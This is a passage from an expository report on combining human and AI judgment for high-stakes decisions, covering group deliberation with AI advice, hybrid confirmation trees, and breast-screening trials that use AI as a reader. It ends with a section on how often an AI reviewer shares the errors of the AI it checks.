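The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. Trusting COMPAS more barely improved the groups' accuracy because COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants. Groups gained about seven correct answers per 100 decisions from the extra trust and lost six or seven. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, groups would have been about 10 percentage points more accurate than individuals, but they would still have accepted more of the AI's mistakes. A panel can therefore become more accurate on average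 while getting worse at stopping wrong recommendations.

Pooling individual choices would not have produced this result. If three people each follow wrong advice 53% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them follows it about 54% of the time, well short of 68%. Discussion seems to have strengthened the AI's influence, and the chat logs contain several possible reasons. Many groups opened by saying whether they agreed with the prediction, and some members reposted it to remind the others. Groups that were stuck sometimes used it as a tiebreaker, as one participant wrote: "Since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The groups had no rule for resolving a split, so the AI in effect had the casting vote. An organisation can avoid this by deciding in advance that a split counts as a refusal or goes to another person.

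Discussion also had benefits. In one group, a member objected that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others quickly dropped the AI's prediction. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups reject the advice when one member strongly disagrees with it, and accept it when everyone is unsure. This would fit their finding that, when people correctly overruled the AI, group members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.81 for people deciding alone.

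Groups also had a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals predicted correctly for 48.4% of Black defendants, about 14 points lower than for White defendants, while groups predicted correctly for 56.9% of Black defendants and 58.7% of White defendants. This is surprising, because COMPAS was more likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants, and groups followed it more than individuals did. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on the study's other measures of fairness.

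The participants were anonymous strangers recruited online, mostly without relevant expertise, who earned a 40-cent bonus for each correct answer. The task was also hard, and people in a pilot without AI advice were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Experts might defer less if they have good reason to trust their own judgment, or more if they have used a tool for years. Assignment was also not fully random, since 22 of the 93 individuals had started in the group condition and moved when no group formed.

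### An artificial devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against a view to test it, as the challenger does on the mosquito panel. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave this role to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. They reasoned that people in the role often argue without conviction and may worry about their standing in the group.

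Participants again predicted reoffending, but each recorded a prediction before seeing the AI's, and the group made its final decision by majority vote. The researchers also deliberately gave an AI adviser a blind spot by removing Black defendants with relatively few previous crimes from its training data. In the test, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

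The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups. Some groups had no devil's advocate, and the rest had one of four versions. The devil's advocate challenged either the AI's recommendation or the group's initial majority, and it either asked three questions at the start or took part throughout. In the versions that took part throughout, the model checked each chat message and replied with an objection if the writer was analysing the case and agreed with the view under challenge.

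Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that challenged the AI's recommendation throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one. The evidence is weak, because the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and this was the best of the four results. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice.

The improvement also came mainly on the kinds of defendant that the adviser's training data covered, not on those missing from it. The devil's advocate was given the defendant's profile and the AI's prediction but no information about the missing data, so it had no basis for objecting more strongly where objections were most useful. Chiang and colleagues suggest that giving it information about the training data might help.

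Members of the most accurate groups gave their own performance the lowest ratings in the experiment. They also found their teammates' contributions less useful than did members of groups without a devil's advocate. An organisation that asks its panel whether a challenger is helping might therefore drop one that works. Some participants were irritated by the model, and one suggested that the group "let the devil dance by its own". Some of this irritation was justified, because the model sometimes repeated itself.

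Real panels also have junior and senior members, and a junior member may not voice a doubt. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes groups with unequal power that included an AI devil's advocate. One junior participant felt less isolated with it there: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior participant doubted it was worth the mental effort.

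*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a version that let the dissenting member send arguments privately to the AI, which paraphrased them in the discussion. This kept the dissenter anonymous, but it often made participants less satisfied and less comfortable about speaking up.

### Second opinions and several AI advisers

Organisations can also show the decision-maker a second opinion alongside the AI's advice. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. The first of three experiments had 428 participants, and some of them also saw the verdict of another person who had read the review without AI advice.

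The second opinion made participants less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and they took longer to decide. The effects were stronger when the second opinion disagreed with the AI more often. A second experiment, with 516 participants, gave similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI, so people seem to have reacted to the disagreement itself.

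An organisation might accept this trade-off for a grave decision. If an AI recommends going ahead, reviewers who trust it less will make fewer false approvals but more false rejections, which is worthwhile when a false approval does much more harm. If the AI recommends refusing, trusting it less leads to more false approvals and fewer false rejections. A second opinion is therefore most useful when the AI recommends an irreversible action.

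In the third experiment, 336 participants could choose when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed wrong AI advice less often without rejecting more of the right advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This evidence is weaker than that from the randomised comparisons, because people who ask for a second opinion may be more careful to begin with.

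In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 260 people to predict a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants gave an initial answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final decision. Each AI was right 70% of the time. People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one on two of the three tasks (73.7% against 70.6% for income). Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

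Agreement among the advisers had a larger effect. The table shows how often people with three AI advisers kept a correct initial answer when two or all three advisers were wrong.

| Task | Two of three AIs wrong | All three AIs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 65% | 32% |

Following advisers who all agree is usually sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they are right 93% of the time when they agree. But these AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, and participants could not tell how much weaker. One participant wrote of feeling obliged "to go along" when the AIs formed a majority. Three AI opinions that share an error can be more misleading than one, so an organisation that shows them to a panel should also explain what data and models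 the AIs have in common.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

In all of these experiments, people saw the AI's output before making their final decision. The hybrid confirmation tree makes the AI a separate reader instead. It applies to questions with two possible answers and has three steps:

1. A person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
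3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and decides it.

Let p be the probability that a person is right and a the probability that the AI is right. If all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second term, the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person sides with the first. In the third, the first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person sides with the AI. If people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the accuracy is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128 = 89.6%.

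A majority vote of three such people is equally accurate by the jury theorem's arithmetic, but it takes more work. The tree needs a second person in 32% of cases, so it uses an average of 1.32 human judgments per case, compared with 2.32 for a three-person vote that stops once two people agree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on six existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and geopolitical forecasting. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The paper's mathematical analysis also shows that the tree is less accurate than a human majority if errors are independent and the AI is less accurate than the average person.

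A second paper, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the tree with using AI as an adviser. The researchers reanalysed 10 datasets containing 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people, some of them medical specialists and others lay people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies and detecting deepfakes. To simulate the tree, they took judgments that people had made without AI advice, formed every possible pair of people, and worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided. They then compared how often these decisions were right with how often people were right after seeing the AI's advice.

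The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 on average). It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Compared with AI advice that came with an explanation, the tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two, and worse in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task at which people barely beat chance without help.

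People did poorly with advice because they could hardly tell when it was right. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. In the example where everyone is 80% accurate, these rates would make the advised person 82.2% accurate, compared with 89.6% for the tree. To match the tree, people would need to accept right advice 60 percentage points more often than wrong advice, but the actual difference was 14 points.

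### What happens when the AI is wrong

The tree was more accurate than advised people on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. In those cases the tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate, but when the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate, a weakness that matters for grave decisions.

If the first person is right and the AI is wrong, the tree's final answer depends on the tiebreaker. Berger and colleagues found that tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of such cases. By contrast, people who reached the right answer themselves and then saw the AI's wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time.

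The tiebreakers never saw the AI's answer, so they were not deferring to it. They often made the same mistake on their own, probably because a case that misleads an AI, such as a cancer that looks like a harmless mole, often misleads people too. As with secret ballots, separation did not make the errors independent. The formula assumes they are independent, so that a tiebreaker who is right 80% of the time overall is also right in 80% of the cases that mislead the AI.

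Per 100 cases, the tree gets about eight more right than advised people when the AI is right, and about three more wrong when the AI is wrong. It therefore loses its advantage if accepting a wrong AI verdict does roughly three times as much harm as overruling a right one. The ratio of harms could easily be higher for an irreversible action.

However, an AI can raise false alarms as well as miss dangers. In all 10 datasets, the tree was better than advised people at identifying positive cases, such as cancers, but it was better at identifying negative cases in only five. An organisation that mainly wants to detect dangers might still prefer the tree. Berger and colleagues point out that it can also have the AI's designers make the AI miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. The tree would then send more doubtful proposals to a second person.

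The tree also lets one person and an AI settle a case without a second person looking at it. In the 80% example, they settle 68% of cases this way, including the 4% where both are wrong. Under a rule that requires two people to approve an action, using the tree would mean counting the AI as one of them.

An organisation could keep the separate judgments without giving the AI an approving vote. Suppose two people must approve, and a third person decides if the AI objects to their approval. If each person and the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, requiring two human approvals without an AI produces 4% false approvals and 36% false rejections. Adding the AI's objection reduces false approvals to 1.4% and raises false rejections to 38.6%. The tree produces 10.4% of each. The AI would help less in practice, because it would miss some of the same dangers as the people.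 But it could not make a false approval more likely, as long as the first two people read the file as carefully as they would without it.

The choice of tiebreaker matters whatever the rule. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. For people in the bottom third, a tree with a tiebreaker from the top third was 17 percentage points more accurate than AI advice. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third, the tree was about one point less accurate than AI advice. An organisation with few experts would therefore do well to save them for disputed cases.

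These results come from simulations. The people in the datasets did not know that their answers, combined with an AI's, might settle a case, or that they were breaking a tie. A tiebreaker who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree may study the case more closely, while a first reader may be less careful knowing that an AI will also read the case. Hospitals have tested related arrangements on real patients in breast screening, where such reactions can affect the outcome.

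### Mixed groups and open-ended questions

People and AI work better together when they make different mistakes, which seems to happen more often on open-ended questions. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,133 written medical cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

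They then combined the lists by computer. After matching different names for the same disease, they gave more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list and to sources that had been more accurate on other cases. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding a single physician improved the result.

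The physicians helped because they often listed diagnoses that the models had missed. Each model's list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, usually in first place. The models also found many of the diagnoses that individual physicians had missed.

Combining people and AI may have worked so well here partly because diagnosis is an open-ended question. Readers who get a diagnosis wrong can name different diseases, so their mistakes are less likely to outvote the correct answer than on a yes-or-no question, where everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* also reports that mixed groups did particularly well on complex, open-ended questions, compared with simple yes-or-no decisions.

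These were again calculations from existing answers, and no physicians met to discuss a case with an AI. The weights came from hundreds of cases with known solutions, and an organisation that makes two grave decisions a year does not have that many. Much stronger models have appeared since the study, so physicians may now add less than they did then.

Before its final yes-or-no vote, a panel can ask an open-ended question by having each member and the AI separately list the most serious ways the action might go wrong. On the mosquito panel, the ecologist's list would include the second species even if no one else's did, and the others could check the old survey before outvoting the ecologist.

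## Clinical studies: breast screening with AI as one of the readers

Breast screening is the best-measured example of these safeguards. Two people read each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), a panel settles the doubtful cases, and cancers that appear later reveal many of the mistakes. In studies of hundreds of thousands of women, researchers have also tried AI in several roles, including as a separate reader, as in the hybrid confirmation tree.

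### How double reading works

In most European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram. If both think it looks normal, the woman receives an all-clear. If they disagree, a panel of two or three specialists decides whether to recall her for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Some programmes also send the panel every case that both readers found suspicious. In the United States, a single reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

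If the all-clear is treated as the action that needs approval, two readers must approve it, and one objection sends the case to arbitration. A missed cancer is then a false approval, and an unnecessary recall is a false rejection. Researchers report sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom screening recalls, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it clears. They also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after an all-clear but before the next screening.

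*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in Norway, where two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Of the 3,024 cancers that screening found, 697 (23%) were flagged by only one of the two radiologists. One reader working alone would have missed about half of those 697, so the second reader raised the number of cancers found by about 13%. In a Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second reader produced almost the same gain, from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screenings, and raised the share of women recalled from 3.0% to 3.6%.

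The Norwegian figures also give a rough test of whether the two readers erred independently. Each flagged about 87% of the detected cancers that the other flagged. If their misses were independent, each would miss 13% of visible cancers and both would miss 13% of 13%, or about 50 cancers. Of the women both readers cleared, 735 developed cancer within two years, though most of those cancers probably weren't visible at the time. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which specialists re-examined the old mammograms and saw signs of 20% to 25% of such cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 31% of 119 Swiss cases. Even at 20%, about 150 of the 735 would have been visible, three times as many as independence predicts. Hindsight inflates such estimates, but the readers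 probably often missed the same cancers, even without seeing each other's answers, because some cancers are hard for anyone to see.

Readers who can see each other's answers are even less independent. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1.1 million women from 43 English screening centres. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second was more likely to agree if they could see that decision. Cases can skip arbitration when both readers agree, so some of these women were probably recalled when arbitration would have prevented it. Where the second reader could not see the first decision, recalls were somewhat less common and 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% elsewhere. The number of cancers found did not clearly differ.

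Panels also make mistakes. Of the 911 interval cancers in the Norwegian data, 117 (12.8%) were in women whom a reader had flagged and the panel had then cleared. The odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for women cleared by a panel as for women cleared by both readers. An objection can therefore be informative even after a panel overrules it, and an organisation that goes ahead despite one has reason to monitor the result more closely.

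### Replacing a reader, adding one or allocating the work

An AI can replace the second reader, join two people as a third reader, or do triage, which means scoring the images first and deciding how many people read each one. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, simulated replacement and several kinds of triage with 122,969 past Norwegian examinations, in which screening had found 752 cancers.

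| Arrangement | Human readings saved | Cases sent to a panel | Share of the 752 cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 0% | 8.8% | 100% |
| AI replaces the second radiologist | 50% | 10.4% | 96% |
| One radiologist reads the lower-scoring half, two read the rest | 25% | 7.9% | 99% |
| AI clears the lower-scoring half, two radiologists read the rest | 50% | 6.5% | 98% |
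| AI clears all but the top-scoring tenth, two radiologists read the rest | 90% | 2.3% | 87% |
| AI alone decides whom to recall | 100% | 0% | 74% |

The comparison favours the existing system because the 752 cancers are those that two radiologists and a panel had found, so two radiologists score 100% by definition. If the AI had replaced the second reader, it would also have sent the panel 77 of the 205 women who later had interval cancers, but old records can't show whether the panel would have agreed with the AI.

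### What the main trials found

In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, AI triaged the mammograms, sending most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. It also advised the radiologists by marking suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 women with AI and 52,872 with ordinary double reading.

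There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was noninferior, meaning not worse by more than a preset margin of 20%, and the screening met that standard. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

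*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports that AI-supported screening in the MASAI trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two people read the mammograms without AI, and reduced reading work by 44%. That reduction implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms in the AI group had only one human reader. The trial is good evidence that one person with AI can do at least as well as two people without it, although the effect of the AI's advice can't be separated from the effect of triage.

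Screening with AI had higher sensitivity and found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would presumably have been found after the two-year follow-up or never. The position paper describes finding them as a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. An organisation that judges its reviewers by how many problems they find could likewise see that count rise much faster than serious failures fall.

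PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, was larger than MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, reports that 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the AI and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6%, with a similar recall rate. The adjustment was necessary because the AI had tagged more of the images in the AI group as normal (59% against 53%), but the adjustment may not have removed every difference between the groups.

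PRAIM's "safety net" preserves more of the reader's own judgment than ordinary advice does. If a radiologist called an image normal and the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses made up 12% of all cancers found in the AI group, though the other reader may have flagged some of them anyway. The study does not establish how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

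The first reading was not fully independent, because radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they opened an image. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged images and 30 seconds on images without a tag or an alert, which may be sensible if the tagged images are easier. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged images in the AI group. In the control group, where they were not shown the tag, they found 25 among 107,164 images that the AI had classed as normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 among the tagged images. The numbers are small and unadjusted, but they are what one would expect if some radiologists relied too much on the tag. The 16 cancers possibly missed are far fewer than the 204 found after radiologists accepted alerts.

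In the ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's answers (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Any of the three could send a case to a panel of two radiologists, who then saw the AI's output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study of 15,356 women in Germany, using a different AI. Because every reader judged every woman's mammograms, the researchers could calculate what each combination of readers would have found.

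| First readers | Sent to panel | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stockholm** | | | |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| **Germany** | | | |
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
| One radiologist and AI | 1,848 | 704 | 110 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 2,264 | 838 | 115 |
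| AI alone | 1,223 | 424 | 102 |

Adding AI as a third reader increased the number of cancers found by 8% in Stockholm and 9.5% in Germany, but the panels had to examine about 100 additional cases for each additional cancer in Stockholm and 86 in Germany. If AI had instead replaced the second radiologist in Stockholm, screening would have found the 19 cancers that only the AI flagged but missed eight that only the second radiologist flagged.

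The AI was useful as a third reader because it made different mistakes from the radiologists. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a relatively low-risk type. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists flagged, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but an AI could find as many cancers as radiologists do and still be worse at detecting the most dangerous ones.

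In the Stockholm study, "AI alone" found 246 cancers, almost as many as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. But at least one radiologist had also flagged 227 of those cancers, and the panel could take that into account. If the AI had really been the only first reader, the panel would have had only the AI's flag to go on and might have dismissed many of the same cases.

### What happened to the AI's early warnings

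A panel that clears a woman doesn't order a biopsy, so these trials could not immediately show how many correct alarms the panels had dismissed. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using old mammograms from women whose later health was known. The study sampled 50,000 women from two London screening centres and analysed 45,602. Most of the others had breast implants or sets of images that Google's AI was not designed to read.

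The human arm of the study used two readers' original decisions. In the AI arm, the AI's decision replaced the second reader's. Working in pairs, 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases from both arms under each centre's usual rules. This was more realistic than simulating the panel, although no patient's care depended on the result.

Using AI halved first-line readings, from 91,204 to 45,602. The reduction would be 46% in practice, because women the AI could not assess would still need two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. They more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and rose by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall. If one arbitration takes as much time as five readings, AI would still save 40% of the total reading time.

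After arbitration, the two arms were about equally accurate, and the AI arm was noninferior within a margin of five percentage points. But before arbitration, readers in the AI arm had flagged many more future cancers. In the table, "before" means at least one first reader flagged the case, and "after" means the panel, if there was one, decided on recall.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
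|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Total sensitivity is only about 50% because Warren and colleagues counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which nobody could have seen at the time. Of the 371 women whose cancers were found later, the AI arm flagged 124 and the human arm 51. After arbitration, 31 and 21 remained, so the AI arm's lead shrank from 73 women to 10. An organisation that tested only the AI would expect a large improvement, but its own panel would then remove most of it.

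The panels also correctly overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 alarms that the AI raised about healthy women. They dismissed about 25 false alarms for each cancer that they wrongly dismissed after a correct AI alarm.

### Why panels overruled correct alarms

In all, the panels overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only later. For 84 of the 93, Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was and compared its position with the boxes the AI had drawn on the images.

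| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other places | 20 |
| One of several cancers | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the 36 cases where the AI had marked the wrong place, it was reasonable for a panel that saw nothing suspicious in the marked area to overrule it. These women were later diagnosed with cancer, but not in the area the AI had marked, so some of its warnings may have been correct by chance. If only the cancers it marked in the right place are counted, the AI's sensitivity before arbitration falls from 27% to 16% for interval cancers and from 29% to 15% for cancers found at the next screening. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a small study of women with previous breast surgery or biopsy markers, similarly found that the AI gave raised scores to 10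 mammograms that preceded interval cancers but marked the wrong area in seven.

The panels' decisions to overrule the AI are harder to explain for the 24 women in whom it marked only the cancer. Some of those cancers may have been too faint for the panel to recognise even with a box around them. The AI did not explain its marks or show how confident it was. It also did not use earlier mammograms, which were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. A panel that saw no change since the last screening had a usually good, but sometimes wrong, reason to dismiss the alarm. False marks probably distracted the panels too. The AI made an average of 1.27 false marks per woman in the overruled cases, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer.

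Distrust may also have contributed. At the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve considered it unreliable when earlier images existed, and twelve said it flagged too many calcifications (tiny calcium deposits). These criticisms were sensible, but a panel that applies a generally sound rule of thumb will miss the exceptions. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the AI's confidence, letting it use earlier images, and telling readers which of its alarms were correct.

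### Alarms from AI and alarms from colleagues

The Stockholm trial allows a direct comparison of how panels respond to flags from people and from AI. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues divided 5,489 examinations by which readers had flagged them.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Cases | Recalled by the panel | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
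| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 38.6% | 25% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one radiologist as one flagged by only the AI. Yet screening found 19 confirmed cancers among the women flagged by only the AI and nine among those flagged by only one radiologist. When exactly two of the three readers flagged a mammogram, a second radiologist's flag added much less information than the AI's did. Screening found cancer in nine of the 629 women (1.4%) flagged by both radiologists but not the AI, and in 61 of the 632 (9.7%) flagged by one radiologist and the AI.

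Comparing how the panels handled AI and radiologist alarms isn't quite a fair test of bias against AI. When only the AI raised an alarm, the panel knew that two radiologists had looked at the images and found nothing. When only one radiologist raised an alarm, one other radiologist and the AI had disagreed. The earlier ScreenTrustCAD paper suggests that the two negative human readings made panels more inclined to dismiss the AI's alarms. The panels may therefore have been deferring to two radiologists more than distrusting the AI.

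The higher share of cancers among recalled AI-only cases suggests, but does not prove, that panels demanded stronger evidence before recalling a case that only AI had flagged. The panels might instead have picked out the few obvious cancers and correctly dismissed the rest. The answer depends on how many of the 1,800 dismissed AI-only cases were cancers, which the researchers could learn only by waiting. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reported that they planned to check for interval cancers later.

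When radiologists see the AI's assessment before giving their own, they may trust it too much. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists double-read and arbitrate 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists worked first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with its output visible. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%, but sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. They found 16 more cancers with AI but missed 39 that they had found without it.

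Most of the changes were from suspicious to normal. One reader made 102 such changes, 32 of them wrong, and only four in the other direction. The radiologists moved towards the AI's threshold even though it flagged too few women in this set. The researchers had set it for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but half the women in the set had cancer.

These results and those from Stockholm suggest that reviewers may give too much weight to an AI's all-clear and too little to its alarm. Both tendencies increase false approvals. The evidence is limited because one study involved only three radiologists and the other could not separate distrust of AI from trust in colleagues. An organisation that mainly fears false approvals could still adopt PRAIM's order of events, in which reviewers commit to a judgment and then have to respond to any objection from the AI. It should also withhold the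 AI's all-clears until reviewers have made that judgment, which PRAIM did not do.

### From thousands of mammograms to a few grave decisions

Some of these lessons depend little on medicine. A separate AI reader moves work from first reviewers to arbitrators, so an organisation that adds one needs enough arbitrators to carefully examine the cases it flags. Changing the arbitration rule can also change how first reviewers work, even if their instructions stay the same. In the human arm of the London study, first readers flagged 11.2% of healthy women at the centre where a panel checked every proposed recall, and 6.4% at the centre where agreed recalls went ahead without a panel check. After arbitration, the two centres were almost equally accurate.

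The accuracy figures are much less transferable. A screening AI answers the same yes-or-no question each time and is trained on many past cases with known outcomes. Google developed its system with data from more than 76,000 women. Even so, its performance may depend on the machine that takes the image. Siemens machines make up 16% of those in the British programme but supplied fewer than 1% of the training images. The AI arm was less sensitive than the human arm on Siemens images, but that group included only 35 women with cancer. In Stockholm, the researchers set the AI's threshold to find 2% more cancers and found 6% more. An organisation that makes two high-consequence decisions a year has too few cases to train such a system or to notice that its threshold is wrong.

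Feedback is slow even in screening. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the health service has started inviting women to a trial that tests whether one specialist, assisted by AI, is enough to read most mammograms. It plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, and interval cancers will take longer to appear. The agency considering whether to release engineered mosquitoes cannot run a comparable trial. If it decides against the release, it will probably never learn whether the release would have been safe.

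Unlike many committees, a screening panel can also test an alarm before deciding whether to believe it, by recalling the woman for a biopsy. A recall causes worry and costs money, but these harms are minor compared with those of an untreated cancer. Similarly, if the AI or the ecologist suspects that a second species lives on the island, the mosquito panel could postpone its vote and send someone to trap insects there. This only works if the objection is specific enough to test. If the AI reports a high risk without identifying the species or the survey behind its concern, the panel is in much the same position as the London readers who found nothing inside the box.

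## Measurements: whether an AI reviewer is independent of the AI it reviews

In the screening trials, the AI and the radiologists had learned to read mammograms in different ways, which helped each catch cancers the other missed. That advantage may disappear when one AI writes the analysis for a high-consequence decision and another AI reviews it. Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes as each other, how leniently they judge models similar to themselves, and how many errors they find in people's work.

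### Different accounts, different models, different errors

Two AI systems can be independent in three senses. They can have separate accounts and permissions, so that neither can both propose an action and carry it out. They can be different models, perhaps from different companies. Or they can make different errors, so that one tends to catch what the other misses. Separate accounts are enough to stop one agent from acting alone, but the reviewer adds a second judgment only if its errors differ from those of the AI it reviews.

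Suppose the mosquito agency has one AI agent write the evidence file and a second agent, with its own login, check it. If both run on the same model, the second will probably misread a survey that the first misread. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this effect by asking small models for rough numerical estimates. On three of four question sets, the errors in two separate answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9. Between different models, the correlation was about 0.6. Using a different model therefore reduced the shared error, but much of it remained.

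### How often models make the same mistake

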